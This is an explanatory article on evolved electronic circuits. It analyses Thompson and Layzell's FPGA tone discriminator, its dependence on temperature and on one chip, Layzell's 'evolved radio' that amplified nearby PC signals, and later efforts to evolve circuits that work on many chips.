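The comparison also makes it harder to tell which parts of the genotype are junk. One circuit could respond to frequency and the other could not, although they differed in details that seem irrelevant, such as the source of an unused input. On a logic diagram, the two would have looked like the same circuit.

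### From a small difference to a steady output

Part A of the final circuit showed similar behaviour inside. Some of its internal signals could oscillate in either of two ways, like the output of the ancestor. Thompson and Layzell could then describe most of what happened over one cycle of the input:

1. The input rises. Within 20 nanoseconds the loops in parts A and B stop, while part C holds the previous answer.
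2. The input stays high for 50 or 500 microseconds. No gate switches, but some physical property of the chip comes to depend on how long the pulse has lasted.
3. The input falls and the loops in part A start to oscillate. Their oscillation over the first 100 nanoseconds differs according to the length of the pulse.
4. Parts B and C convert this difference into a 0 or a 1, within 200 nanoseconds of the fall.
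5. The loop in part C keeps the output steady while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating, until the next pulse.

They understood well how parts B and C turned part A's first oscillations into a steady output, and they simulated it successfully. So the earlier simulation seems to have failed because nothing in it made part A start differently after a long pulse than after a short one.

The grey cells matter where signals leave part A. The delays on the connections from part A to parts B and C were crucial because those parts had to detect a difference between two fast oscillations. Suppose a gate outputs a 1 only while two oscillating signals are both high, and each is high for 10 nanoseconds at a time (the numbers are illustrative). If the signals arrive together, they overlap for the full 10 nanoseconds, but if one arrives 8 nanoseconds late, they overlap for only 2, which may be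 too short for the gate to respond.

Every grey cell was either on the path of these signals or immediately beside it. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, the effect was similar to that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. They concluded that the grey cells fine-tuned some particularly sensitive delays. This explains why a cell with no path to the output could matter. It also fits the mild effect of clamping some grey cells, since a slightly wrong delay might cause only occasional errors.

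The explanation is convincing, but it rests on indirect evidence, namely the position of the grey cells and the similarity between the simulated and real faults. It also doesn't cover how a cell changes the delay of a signal passing next to it. Thompson's two guesses from 1996, the power supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling, could both do this, so the later account makes their possible role more specific without establishing which one was responsible.

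### What stored the length of the pulse?

Nobody had identified the physical property that changed during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell guessed that an unknown parasitic capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but said they could not yet be sure.

It is easy to see why a capacitance would be suitable. When a capacitor charges through a resistor, its voltage covers a fraction

1 − e^(−t/RC)

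of the distance to its final value in time t, where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. If RC were 200 microseconds, the voltage would cover about 22% of the distance during the 50-microsecond pulse and about 92% during the 500-microsecond one. A voltage can also drift a little without any gate switching, as long as every gate still treats it as the same logic value. Once the input fell and the loops were free to oscillate, their high gain could amplify the difference.

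But stray capacitances on a chip are tiny. An RC of 200 microseconds requires a resistance of 200 million ohms if the capacitance is one picofarad (a millionth of a millionth of a farad). A switched-on transistor has a resistance many thousands of times lower, so a wire driven by an ordinary gate would charge within nanoseconds. If the guess is right, it seems some part of the chip must be almost isolated, so that charge can leak in or out only slowly. The XC6216 may have such a part, but Thompson and Layzell did not find one.

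Their analysis was useful even without this answer. They were worried that a circuit with unusual dynamics might work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, a fault that would not show up in the short tests used during evolution. In this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back to a stable logic state, so odd behaviour has little opportunity to build up from one cycle to the next. The loop in part C does keep its previous value, but the next pulse can overwrite it. They concluded that such a change was highly unlikely. This conclusion does not cover changes caused by something outside the circuit's own dynamics, such as ageing or a change in temperature.

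### "Thirty-seven gates, five of them disconnected"

Popular accounts of the experiment often give the wrong number of cells. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) and Christ's College, Cambridge's *The Descent Of The Man-Made* both report that the circuit used 37 of its 100 logic gates, five of which were disconnected from the rest. These numbers probably come from Davidson's article, which describes 32 essential cells plus "a further five cells" with no route to the output. But Thompson counts 32 cells in the whole working circuit, and his diagram of that circuit includes the grey cells. His text does not say how many of them were grey.

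Clamping the bottom-right grey cell severely disrupted the circuit, but clamping one in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Damn Interesting therefore exaggerates the importance of most of the five cells when it reports that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart if Thompson disabled any one of them.

The same article proposes magnetic fields as the most likely way these cells affected the others. Electromagnetic coupling was one of Thompson's two guesses in 1996, but no test had favored it over the other, and by 2007 the analysis that linked the grey cells to signal delays was eight years old. The grey cells also don't explain the timing mechanism. They adjusted the delays of signals that already carried information about the pulse, and nothing in the analysis suggests that they stored the pulse's length.

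Christ's College, Cambridge also says that the circuit did not use the usual on and off states of its transistors and seemed to use each one as an analogue device. Before 1999 this was a reasonable inference from the strange waveforms of the earlier generations. Later measurements showed that while the input was high, all the gates were at ordinary logic values, as the logic diagram predicted. The diagram failed to predict the circuit's behaviour only when the input fell, because nothing in it could make the oscillations start differently after a long pulse than after a short one.

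## How far did the circuit depend on its temperature and its chip?

The circuit stored the length of a pulse in some property of the silicon, so anything that altered the silicon could alter the circuit's timing. In 1996 Thompson tested this by heating and cooling the chip, and then by moving the circuit to other cells.

### A light bulb and an open window

Thompson fed the circuit square waves from 31.25 kHz down to 0.625 kHz and used the integrator to average the output over five seconds. He first did this with the chip's case at 31.2 °C, a typical temperature for the evolutionary run. He repeated the test at 43.0 °C by putting a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, and at 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening.

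At 31.2 °C, the output was mixed only at input frequencies between about 1.6 and 4.5 kHz. The faster test tone could therefore have dropped to less than half its frequency, and the slower one could have risen by about half, before the output became mixed.

Heating moved the mixed range towards higher frequencies, and cooling moved it towards lower ones. At 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady and dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone was faulty instead, jumping to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

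At 31.2 °C, the chip treated every pulse longer than about 310 microseconds as long, and no pulse shorter than about 110 microseconds as long. The hot chip treated some pulses of 48 microseconds as long, and the cold chip treated some pulses of 480 microseconds as short.

Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the population had experienced during evolution, which he thought was all anyone could reasonably expect. The two temperatures at which he reports faults were 19.5 °C apart, so the perfect range could have been nearly that wide, and even at those temperatures the output was right most of the time. Davidson wrote that the circuit worked only over a 10 °C range, a limit that Thompson did not report.

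### Why the timing drifted

The tones came from outside the chip, so their periods stayed the same when the chip warmed up. The circuit could time them only against the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with temperature.

Suppose a stray capacitance did store the length of the pulse, as Thompson and Layzell guessed. The circuit would then treat a pulse as long once the voltage had covered some fraction f of the distance to its final value. That takes a time

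t = RC ln(1/(1 − f)).

The boundary between short and long pulses is therefore proportional to RC. If warming the chip halves R, it also halves the boundary, whatever the value of f. To keep the boundary constant, the circuit would need a second effect that cancelled the first. Analogue designers add such compensation deliberately, but an evolutionary search selects for it only if the temperature varies enough during the tests to affect the scores.

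The boundary moved to shorter pulses when the chip was hot, which suggests that the circuit did not store the pulse length as a fixed number of gate delays. Transistors settle faster when they are cold, which, as Davidson notes, lets computer hobbyists run a cooled microprocessor at a higher speed. A fixed number of gate delays would therefore have taken longer on a hot chip, and the boundary would have moved to longer pulses.

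When the temperature rose by 11.8 °C, the shortest pulse that the circuit could take for a long one fell from about 110 microseconds to 48 or less. Gate delays change far less than this over such a small range. But leakage, the tiny current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off, typically doubles with every rise of about 10 °C. If charge was leaking into or out of an almost isolated part of the chip, the process would have sped up by roughly the observed amount. This fits Thompson and Layzell's guess but is far from proof. Three temperatures are too few to identify the component responsible, and some of the shift may have come from the sensitive delays in the rest of the circuit.

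A clocked digital circuit contains the same kind of transistors, but its design keeps their delays from affecting the answer. In a counter with a 1 MHz quartz clock, for example, heat slows the gates without changing the number of ticks in each cycle of a tone. If the counter's slowest path takes 100 nanoseconds, the gates could take nine times as long and every result would still arrive before the next tick, 1,000 nanoseconds later. Beyond that limit, the storage elements start to store wrong values, and the count can become badly wrong.

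Digital circuits usually behave the same as the temperature changes until they are close to their thermal limits, and then fail abruptly. Davidson gives the usual working range of a microprocessor as −20 to 80 °C. A quartz crystal's frequency also drifts with temperature, but usually by no more than a few millionths per degree. The evolved circuit worked over a much narrower temperature range, and its errors appeared gradually at the edges.

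### Moving the circuit to other cells

Heating a chip affects all its components at once, while moving the circuit to another chip may make some components slightly faster and others slightly slower. No two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances, and the circuit might have come to rely on those of the chip it evolved on. Thompson considered this the outstanding problem with unconstrained evolution.

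He first stayed on the same chip and loaded each circuit in the final population, one at a time, into a completely different 10 by 10 region. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness, which is equivalent to reducing the difference between the average outputs for the two tones from about 5 volts to about 4.65. For example, the output could have been at the wrong level 7% of the time during one tone and always right during the other. Such a circuit still separates the tones, but nobody could rely on its output at any given moment.

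Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue there, and after 100 generations it had restored perfect performance. That took about seven hours, compared with two weeks for the original run.

He then moved the new population back to the original region. The circuit that had been fittest in the new region got worse, but another member of the population worked perfectly.

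The 7% loss is small compared with that of the simulated oscillator, which performed no better than a random circuit when its gates received new delays. But the simulation was a more severe test, because a gate's delay could change from 1 nanosecond to 5, whereas delays in two regions of the same chip should differ much less.

Two regions of one chip also share a manufacturing history, so they are probably more alike than two separate chips. Thompson and Layzell later loaded the circuit onto a second XC6216 that was not used in the evolutionary run. The circuit performed worse there too, but they did not report how much worse.

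### Overfitting to a piece of silicon

This problem is usually called overfitting, in which a procedure fits the accidental features of its examples as well as the general pattern. For example, a curve that passes exactly through ten noisy measurements may predict the eleventh badly. Thompson's search had only one example of the hardware, a group of 100 cells, so the scores could not show whether a circuit relied on properties that all XC6216 chips share or on properties that only those cells had.

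A circuit that would have worked on any chip had no advantage in the search over one with the same score that worked only in the corner of the chip where it evolved. An adjustment that suited the local delays, however, raised the score immediately. Taubes reports in *Evolving A Conscious Machine* that Thompson described the problem as overexploiting the physics of the chips.

Temperature is a partial exception, because it varied during the run and the final circuit worked over the whole range. Selection for tolerance may not be the reason. Each generation took only about four minutes, so all fifty circuits competed at almost the same temperature. A population that could adapt to new silicon in seven hours might also have kept adapting as the laboratory warmed and cooled. Another possible reason is that the tones were a factor of ten apart, so the boundary between them could drift a long way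 before it caused an error. Thompson nevertheless cited the temperature and relocation results together in support of a plan to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, under different conditions.

The circuits in the population were near-copies, but they still differed in some bits, which may be why one of them suited the new region so well. Even the source of an unused input can matter on a real chip, as it seems to have done in the first ancestor that responded to frequency. Differences like these could slightly alter a delay. In the original region, many of them probably affected the score too little for selection to remove them. In the new region, one circuit's combination of differences may have happened to correct the timing. The 100 generations after the move would then have mostly retuned an existing design, which would explain why adapting took so little time.

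The relocation test does not show whether the near-perfect circuit was specially suited to the new region or simply more tolerant than the others. Thompson does not report how well it had worked in the old region. The difference matters to anyone who wants a portable circuit, one whose configuration also works on other hardware of the same type. Tests on several chips would only have to pick out tolerant circuits if the population already contained them, but the search would have to find a different design if each circuit suited only one region.

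An evolved configuration may stop working even on its original hardware. *Evolution in Materio* describes a later device that used liquid crystal, a material far less stable than silicon, to tell a 100 Hz square wave from a 5 kHz one. A successful configuration failed when the experimenters reloaded it, but the behaviour returned after the population containing it had evolved for another two or three generations.

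### Did it work on only one chip?

In the popular version of the story, the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved. Taubes makes a strong form of this claim about all of Thompson's evolved circuits, writing that they "wouldn't work" if you changed the temperature by a few degrees or loaded them onto another apparently identical chip. Damn Interesting is more careful and says that the final program did not work reliably on other FPGAs of the same type. But one reader who commented on the article took this to mean that the design worked on only one individual chip.

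Whether the claim is true depends on what "worked" means. If it means giving a steady, correct output at all times, the evidence from the second chip supports the claim, although one other chip is a small sample. If it means being able to tell the tones apart at all, the published results do not support the claim. The measured loss in another region was 7%, and Thompson and Layzell reported worse performance on the second chip, not a complete failure.

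The tone discriminator worked perfectly across a 10 °C range. When the chip was almost 12 °C hotter than usual, the circuit's output for one tone was wrong a small fraction of the time. Taubes's version of the claim about temperature is therefore wrong for this circuit.

The best circuit lost fitness when it was moved to other cells on the same chip, so it depended on something more local than the chip as a whole. The popular version is also misleading here, because it leads people to look for something special about one particular chip. Davidson described the circuit's behavior correctly in 1997, reporting that it was unreliable on another group of cells, while another circuit from the final generation worked there.

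A circuit could also come to depend on the computer attached to it. Taubes reports that some of Thompson's circuits, which he does not identify, somehow picked up what the PC was doing as it ran the genetic algorithm. When Thompson slightly changed the PC's program during a public demonstration, the circuit stopped working.

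## How did circuits evolved to oscillate come to amplify radio signals?

An evolving circuit could also make use of equipment it wasn't wired to. Paul Layzell, who analysed the tone discriminator with Thompson, found this when he tried to evolve oscillators from transistors. Some high-scoring circuits did not really oscillate. They seem to have picked up signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them, and the scoring formula gave this output almost as high a score as a true oscillation.

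### A board of programmable switches

Layzell built his own hardware because FPGAs were hard to study. Test equipment can reach only an FPGA's outer pins, and an experimenter cannot change the type of cells or the layout of the wires between them. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes his circuit board, which has 48 wires and about 1,500 programmable analogue switches arranged in a triangle. Up to six smaller boards plug into it, each taking up to eight of the wires. They carry the components the experimenter chooses for the search, such as transistors. Closing a switch joins two wires, so the search can connect the components in every possible combination. A PC sets all the switches in less than a millisecond.

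The switches on this board are semiconductor devices, packed 128 to a chip, and they don't make the perfect connections and gaps shown on a circuit diagram. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms with a little capacitance and inductance, and an open one still lets a minute current through. Every connection the search makes therefore adds, in effect, another component to the circuit.

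The switches' resistance prevents any random configuration from destroying the board. A switch burns out at about 25 milliamps, but any short circuit between the power lines passes through at least two switches, each with a resistance of 50 ohms. A 2.5-volt supply can therefore drive no more than 2.5 / (50 + 50) = 0.025 amps, or 25 milliamps.

Layzell's first experiment showed that the search could use this resistance too. He gave the genetic algorithm a poor NOT gate (an inverter) that he had designed around one transistor. Over about 470 generations, the best score rose from 32,000 to 97,000, out of a possible 140,000. The improved gate was still a single transistor with its power, input and output lines at essentially the same points. The main change was that the search had connected the transistor to 0 volts through every path that was still free. The gate worked better with a low resistance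 on that side of the transistor, and each additional switch in parallel lowered it. Two 50-ohm switches, for example, have a combined resistance of 25 ohms.

Random configurations were another problem, because closing half the switches connects nearly every wire to every other and shorts out the transistors. For a later NOT gate, with ten transistors, Layzell used an encoding that limited the number of closed switches. Each of the 48 rows had one bit for the switch to its own column and three entries of seven bits, six to identify another column and one to set whether to connect to it. The genotype was therefore 48 × (1 + 3 × 7) = 1,056 bits long. The first crude NOT gate appeared after about 200 generations. An earlier run with one bit per switch took about 2,000, though it also had only two transistors.

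The Motherboard was one of the first boards on which a search could arrange individual transistors. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) later extended this approach to robots guided by a camera.

### A 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors

Layzell then used the board for a harder task, which Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). The search had to build a 25 kHz oscillator from ten bipolar transistors, with no capacitors available. In a bipolar transistor, a small current at one terminal controls a much larger current between the other two.

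A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and a lower frequency needs a larger RC, the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. With a 10,000-ohm resistor, an RC of 10 microseconds, a quarter of one cycle at 25 kHz, needs a capacitor of one nanofarad. That is hundreds of times a stray capacitance of a few picofarads. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them as separate parts, at some expense. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator that had a precise frequency without a large capacitor. The tone discriminator gave him some reason to expect that parasitic effects could provide the timing.

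A network of transistors is less likely to oscillate than a network of logic gates. A feedback loop of gates will often oscillate without any special adjustment, as a ring of three inverters does. A transistor amplifies well only when its operating point, the steady voltages and currents at its terminals, is in a suitable range. Outside that range, its output saturates and it barely amplifies. To oscillate, a transistor network needs suitable operating points and enough feedback, with the right timing, to sustain the signal.

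A random network is extremely unlikely to meet these conditions. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation. If nothing in the population oscillates, every circuit gets the same score and selection cannot favor any of them.

He therefore rewarded the amplitude of the output even if the output was only noise. All circuits contain some noise, and a circuit with an unusually noisy output probably has at least one transistor that is amplifying. Amplification is a useful first step towards oscillation because an oscillator is basically an amplifier that supplies its own input, but an amplifier can also get its input from somewhere else.

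### What the formula rewarded

The PC took 20 readings of each circuit at intervals of 100 microseconds, or 10,000 a second. This is too slow to record a 25 kHz wave directly, because it would give the same pattern of readings as a 5 kHz wave, an error called aliasing. Layzell avoided the problem by putting a converter between the board and the PC. It produced a steady voltage proportional to the frequency of the circuit's output, as long as the output's amplitude was more than 10 millivolts. A rectifier measured the amplitude in a similar way.

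After loading a circuit, the program waited 5 milliseconds for the converter and the rectifier to settle. It then took the 20 readings, which covered 2 milliseconds, and calculated

fitness = a + k × (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) × (f₀ − |f₀ − f|), if f is above 60 Hz,

fitness = a, otherwise.

- a is the average amplitude of the output over the 20 readings.
- f is the average frequency, and fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies. Their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and close to 0 for one that varies widely.
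- f₀ is the target of 25 kHz. The last bracket is largest when f equals f₀, and it shrinks by 1 Hz for every hertz of error in either direction.
- k is the converter's constant. Layzell set the converter to give 3 volts at 25 kHz, so k is 0.12 volts per kilohertz and the frequency part of the score can't exceed 3.

The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude hum from the mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain. So Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pass on an outside signal, at least at that frequency.

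The table compares three circuits. The values are assumed for illustration, with the amplitude in volts.

| Circuit | a | Average f | Range of f during the test | Frequency part | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean oscillator | 0.10 | 25.0 kHz | 24.9–25.1 kHz | 2.98 | 3.08 |
| Amplifier of random noise | 0.03 | 22.0 kHz | 10–40 kHz | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Amplifier of a briefly steady outside signal | 0.03 | 24.5 kHz | 24–25 kHz | 2.82 | 2.85 |

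The third circuit generates no oscillation of its own, yet it gets 93% of the clean oscillator's score because the test lasts only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. If the test lasted a tenth of a second and the outside signal wandered between 15 and 30 kHz during that time, averaging 22 kHz, the circuit would score about 1.35, less than half the oscillator's score.

Bird and Layzell attribute the result to the reward for amplifiers. That reward explains how such circuits could get started, since amplification could raise a weak signal to the 10 millivolts the converter needed. But if both parts of the formula are in volts, amplitude accounts for only about 1% of the third circuit's score. Nearly all of the score comes from the frequency, and a circuit scored the same whether it generated that frequency or received it.

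### Ten oscillators that nobody could fully explain

Ten of the 20 runs produced successful oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the 25 kHz target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

The two researchers had difficulty finding out how the circuits worked. They probed a typical one with an oscilloscope and ruled out beating, the mechanism that Thompson and colleagues had found in their simulated oscillator. They also simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

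Layzell had designed the board so that he could measure any point of a circuit. In practice he could measure every wire, but not the circuitry inside the switch chips, which Bird and Layzell thought almost certainly played an important part. An open switch has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a stray capacitance would charge slowly through it. This could in principle have provided the timing, but nobody has shown that the oscillators used it.

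The frequency also depended on the individual transistors. When Bird and Layzell replaced them with nominally identical ones, it changed by as much as 30%, which would take a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. Transistors of the same type can differ enough to explain this. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, whose current gain is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. An amplifier with just two external resistors can work with one BC109 and fail with another. Engineers usually choose a design that works with any gain above a minimum, though it needs about four times as many external components. As with the tone discriminator, testing on a single set of components gave designs that tolerate such variation no advantage.

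### An aerial made of circuit-board tracks

Some other circuits scored highly but showed no stable oscillation on an oscilloscope. Their output was only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals had been steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to score well.

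A circuit needs two things to pick up such a signal. One is an aerial, a conductor in which an outside field can produce a voltage. The other is a very high input impedance, which means that the input lets hardly any current through. A weak field can drive only a tiny current. If that current is one nanoamp (a billionth of an amp), it produces just 50 billionths of a volt across a closed 50-ohm switch, but a tenth of a volt across 100 million ohms. (These figures are for a steady current. At 25 kHz, stray capacitance would make the second one much smaller.)

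The printed metal tracks on the Motherboard acted as the aerial. They led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the high impedance. So the circuit took its input from a connection that was switched off, which a circuit diagram would normally leave out.

Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by having a person bring a hand close to the board. The steady part of the output voltage rose and stayed high while the person remained there, but fell if the person was then earthed (connected electrically to the ground). An electrometer, which detects electric charge while drawing almost no current, behaves in the same way. A person's body usually carries some charge, which can affect a nearby conductor without touching it. In a circuit with a low input impedance, the effect would disappear almost at once. Bird and Layzell saw this electrometer-like response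 to a nearby hand in many of the circuits that did not oscillate.

A second account of the experiment, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003), caused some confusion about who had made the aerial. The first printing said "We achieved this", which implied that the researchers had connected the tracks to the open switch themselves. The journal's editors had introduced the error, and they later published a correction stating that the circuits had done it.

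### Was it a radio?

Bird and Layzell used the word "radio" generously. A broadcast receiver selects one frequency from many and extracts the sound encoded in it. The published accounts describe an aerial and an amplifier, but they do not report that the evolved circuits could select a frequency or extract sound.

The circuits may not have been receiving radio waves in the usual sense either. If the incoming signal was at about 25 kHz, its wavelength was 12 kilometres, so a PC a few metres away would have acted on the tracks mainly through its nearby electric field, much as the charged hand did. A signal in this range is plausible because PC power supplies and monitors of that period commonly worked at tens of kilohertz.

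There is good evidence that the circuits amplified something from outside. Their output was weak and unsteady, unlike that of the working oscillators, and the hand test showed that circuits on the board could respond to nearby electric charge. The evidence that the signal came from PCs is less direct. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, then name the PCs as the source without qualification. They could have checked whether the output disappeared when they switched off each PC in turn, apart from the one controlling the board, or when they put the board in a metal box, but neither account mentions such a test.

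The two accounts also do not give the frequency of the signals, a diagram of any of the circuits, or the number of circuits that behaved in this way. Ten of the 20 runs did not produce a successful oscillator, but the accounts do not specify what those runs produced instead, or whether the radios came from them. Bird and colleagues refer readers to Layzell's 2001 doctoral thesis for a fuller description of the research. Still, interference from PCs is a reasonable explanation, since the laboratory contained several likely sources and the circuits were sensitive enough to pick up their signals.

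The press simplified the story slightly. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated" by sending a computer's hum straight through to the oscilloscope. The papers refer to "some circuits", and the score came from the converter and the rectifier, not the oscilloscope. Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the work to a team from Duke University, but Bird was at Sussex and Layzell had moved from there to Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. The researchers were most interested in the fact that the circuit had acquired a sensor nobody had specified, like an electrochemical "ear" that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

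### An oscilloscope that completed a circuit

Layzell had already seen a circuit on the Motherboard come to depend on laboratory equipment. He had evolved that circuit, another NOT gate, from a random population with only two transistors available. Each test used 100 inputs in random order, half high and half low. The score was the sum of the output voltages for the low inputs minus the sum for the high ones, in millivolts. With a 2.8-volt supply, a perfect gate would score 50 × 2,800 = 140,000.

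For about 2,000 generations, no circuit scored consistently above zero. Near-perfect gates then appeared within the next 50 generations, and the final one scored around 133,000. Its output looked almost perfect on the oscilloscope, but its wiring made no sense, because a NOT gate has to bring its output down towards 0 volts when its input is high, and this one had no connection to the board's 0-volt line.

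The oscilloscope was providing the path to 0 volts through its 10-million-ohm input resistance. When Layzell unplugged it, the gate stopped working. The circuit also worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistance. This evidence is better than what he and Bird later published for the radio, because he both removed the suspected cause and reproduced its effect in a model.

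Although the gate failed when a measuring instrument was removed, it was not unusually sensitive in other respects. Its scores were almost identical when Layzell replaced the board that carried its transistors with others.

### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, but unplugging the iron had apparently still sent a tiny disturbance through the supply, which was enough to stop the circuits from oscillating.

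When Bird and Layzell loaded the same configuration again, it oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off, so the circuit didn't need the iron in the way the NOT gate needed the oscilloscope. The circuit seems to have had at least two lasting states, one oscillating and one not. The disturbance apparently pushed it out of the oscillating state, and reloading the configuration restored that state.

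This restart worked only if the PC set the switches in the original order, even though a different order produced identical final connections. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit relied on some initial condition, such as a charge, that arose only from that sequence. For example, a wire briefly connected to the supply while the switches are being set can hold its charge for a while after an open switch isolates it. In another sequence, the wire might never be connected to the supply.

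## Can testing under many conditions produce a circuit that works on any chip?

Thompson's search scored every candidate on a single group of cells, so a circuit could depend on the peculiarities of those cells without lowering its score. In his 1996 paper, he planned instead to run each candidate on about ten chips of the same type and score it on its ability to work on all of them.

The chips would come from separate production batches, to make them as different as possible. Peltier heat pumps, which use an electric current to move heat, would hold them at different temperatures, and the supply voltages would vary. He called the apparatus the Evolvatron. A circuit's operational envelope is the range of chips, temperatures, voltages and other conditions in which it must work.

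All the chips could test the same candidate at once, so a generation would take no longer than before. Testing each candidate ten times in a row on one chip would have lengthened the original run from about two weeks to nearly five months, not counting the time to heat and cool the chip.

Thompson warned that success was "not certain", because he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. But he saw good reason to think that a search could be designed to find general solutions more easily than specialised ones. One possible reason is that a circuit tuned to ten chips has to use the same 1,800 bits to suit ten sets of delays, and an adjustment that helps on one chip may make the circuit work worse on another. A design that relies only on what the chips have in common avoids this conflict.

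### Turning ten results into one score

Thompson's plan does not specify how to combine the results from different chips, and the method chosen affects which circuits survive. Suppose circuit A scores 1.00 on chip 1 and 0.50 on chip 2, while circuit B scores 0.85 on both.

| Circuit | Score on chip 1 only | Mean of both chips | Worst of both chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

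A search that uses only chip 1 selects A. A search that uses the mean or the worst score selects B.

With more chips, the circuit with the best mean score may not have the best worst-case score. If A scores 1.00 on nine chips and 0.50 on a tenth, its mean is 0.95, which is higher than B's. But B still has the higher worst-case score, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the circuit to work on every chip.

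However, a worst-case score gives the search little guidance at the start. When a circuit begins to separate the tones on one chip out of ten, its mean score rises slightly but its worst score stays near zero, so selection on the worst score cannot favour it. The mean is also less noisy. If the noise on each chip is independent and of the same size, averaging ten readings cuts the noise to about a third, while the worst-case score depends heavily on one unusually low reading. A search could start with the mean and give more weight to the worst chips later.

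Thompson's original formula has another weakness when there are several chips. It ignores which tone produces the high output, so a configuration could go high for the 1 kHz tone on one chip and for the 10 kHz tone on another, and receive the maximum score on both. To prevent this, the program could average the signed differences across the chips and take the absolute value only at the end, so that +1 on one chip and −1 on another would average to zero.

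### Five chips at the limits of the envelope

Thompson tried a smaller version of his plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley's review, he first listed conditions that affected the tone discriminator's performance, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing variation, the chip's packaging, its electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip.

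He then took the final population from the 1996 experiment and evolved it further on five different FPGAs kept at the limits of this envelope. Its circuits could already separate the tones, which may have made the task easier, but they were also near-copies of a design tuned to one chip, which may have made it harder.

Gordon and Bentley report that Thompson found some robustness "in four out of five cases". They suggest that the genetic algorithm and the chip's design favoured circuits that could cope with varied operating conditions.

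Their summary doesn't specify whether a "case" is a chip or a run of the search. If the cases were chips, the final circuit was still unreliable on one of the five used to score it. If they were runs, four searches succeeded and one failed, which would be better for an engineer who could run the search again. The review also gives no scores for a sixth chip or for conditions outside the tests. The study therefore supports the claim that scoring on several chips made the circuits more tolerant, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have worked on every XC6216.

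### A clock that the search could ignore

In a later experiment, reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell again tested circuits across the operational envelope. Gordon and Bentley explain that the circuits also received a 6 MHz oscillator signal, which the search could use or ignore. Unlike in a conventional clocked design, the gates did not have to wait for this signal.

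A stable external signal gives every chip the same time reference, so a circuit could distinguish tones like those used in 1996 by counting cycles instead of relying on delays in the silicon.

Without such a signal, testing on more chips might not be enough. If leakage current doubles with every 10 °C rise, it grows about a thousandfold over a range of 100 °C, while the two tones differ in frequency by only a factor of ten. A circuit that timed pulses by leakage alone would therefore fail over most of that range unless it evolved a way to compensate.

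The circuit that evolved in the 2000 experiment used the 6 MHz signal. When Thompson and Layzell simulated it with PSPICE's digital simulator, it behaved exactly as it did on the chip. Their simulations of the original tone discriminator had never worked. The new circuit apparently needed no physical effect that a digital simulation leaves out.

The circuit still did not look like a conventional design. Its simulated waveforms contained many transient signals, which a designer would normally suppress or wait out. Thompson therefore hypothesized that evolution can find circuits that fit the digital abstraction, and are robust as a result, but that people would not consider designing.

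The match with the simulation is good evidence of how this circuit worked, but weaker evidence that it would work on other chips. A digital simulator includes gate delays, so a circuit can match its simulation and still depend on particular delays, as Thompson and colleagues' simulated oscillator did. Gordon and Bentley do not report how the 2000 circuit performed on chips or in conditions not used in the search.

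The experiment also does not separate the effect of the clock from that of the varied tests. A search on a single chip with the same clock signal might have produced a similar circuit, since counting clock cycles could be an easy solution even if the search didn't reward robustness. To find out, someone would have to run the search with and without the clock, on one chip and on several, and test all the resulting circuits on new chips.

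### Hardware and simulation in one population

Another way to discourage dependence on one chip is to test some of the circuits in a simulator. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, introduced this method in their 2000 paper *Mixtrinsic Evolution*. They wanted circuits that worked both in simulation and on hardware. A circuit evolved in simulation may fail on a real chip because the model is inaccurate or incomplete. If a circuit evolved on hardware fails in simulation, engineers can't use the simulator to analyse it.

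Gordon and Bentley give an example of the first kind of failure. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in the SPICE simulator but could not build them, partly because simulators often allow extremely high currents. The simulations also ran at exactly 27 °C, so selection did not favour circuits that worked at other temperatures.

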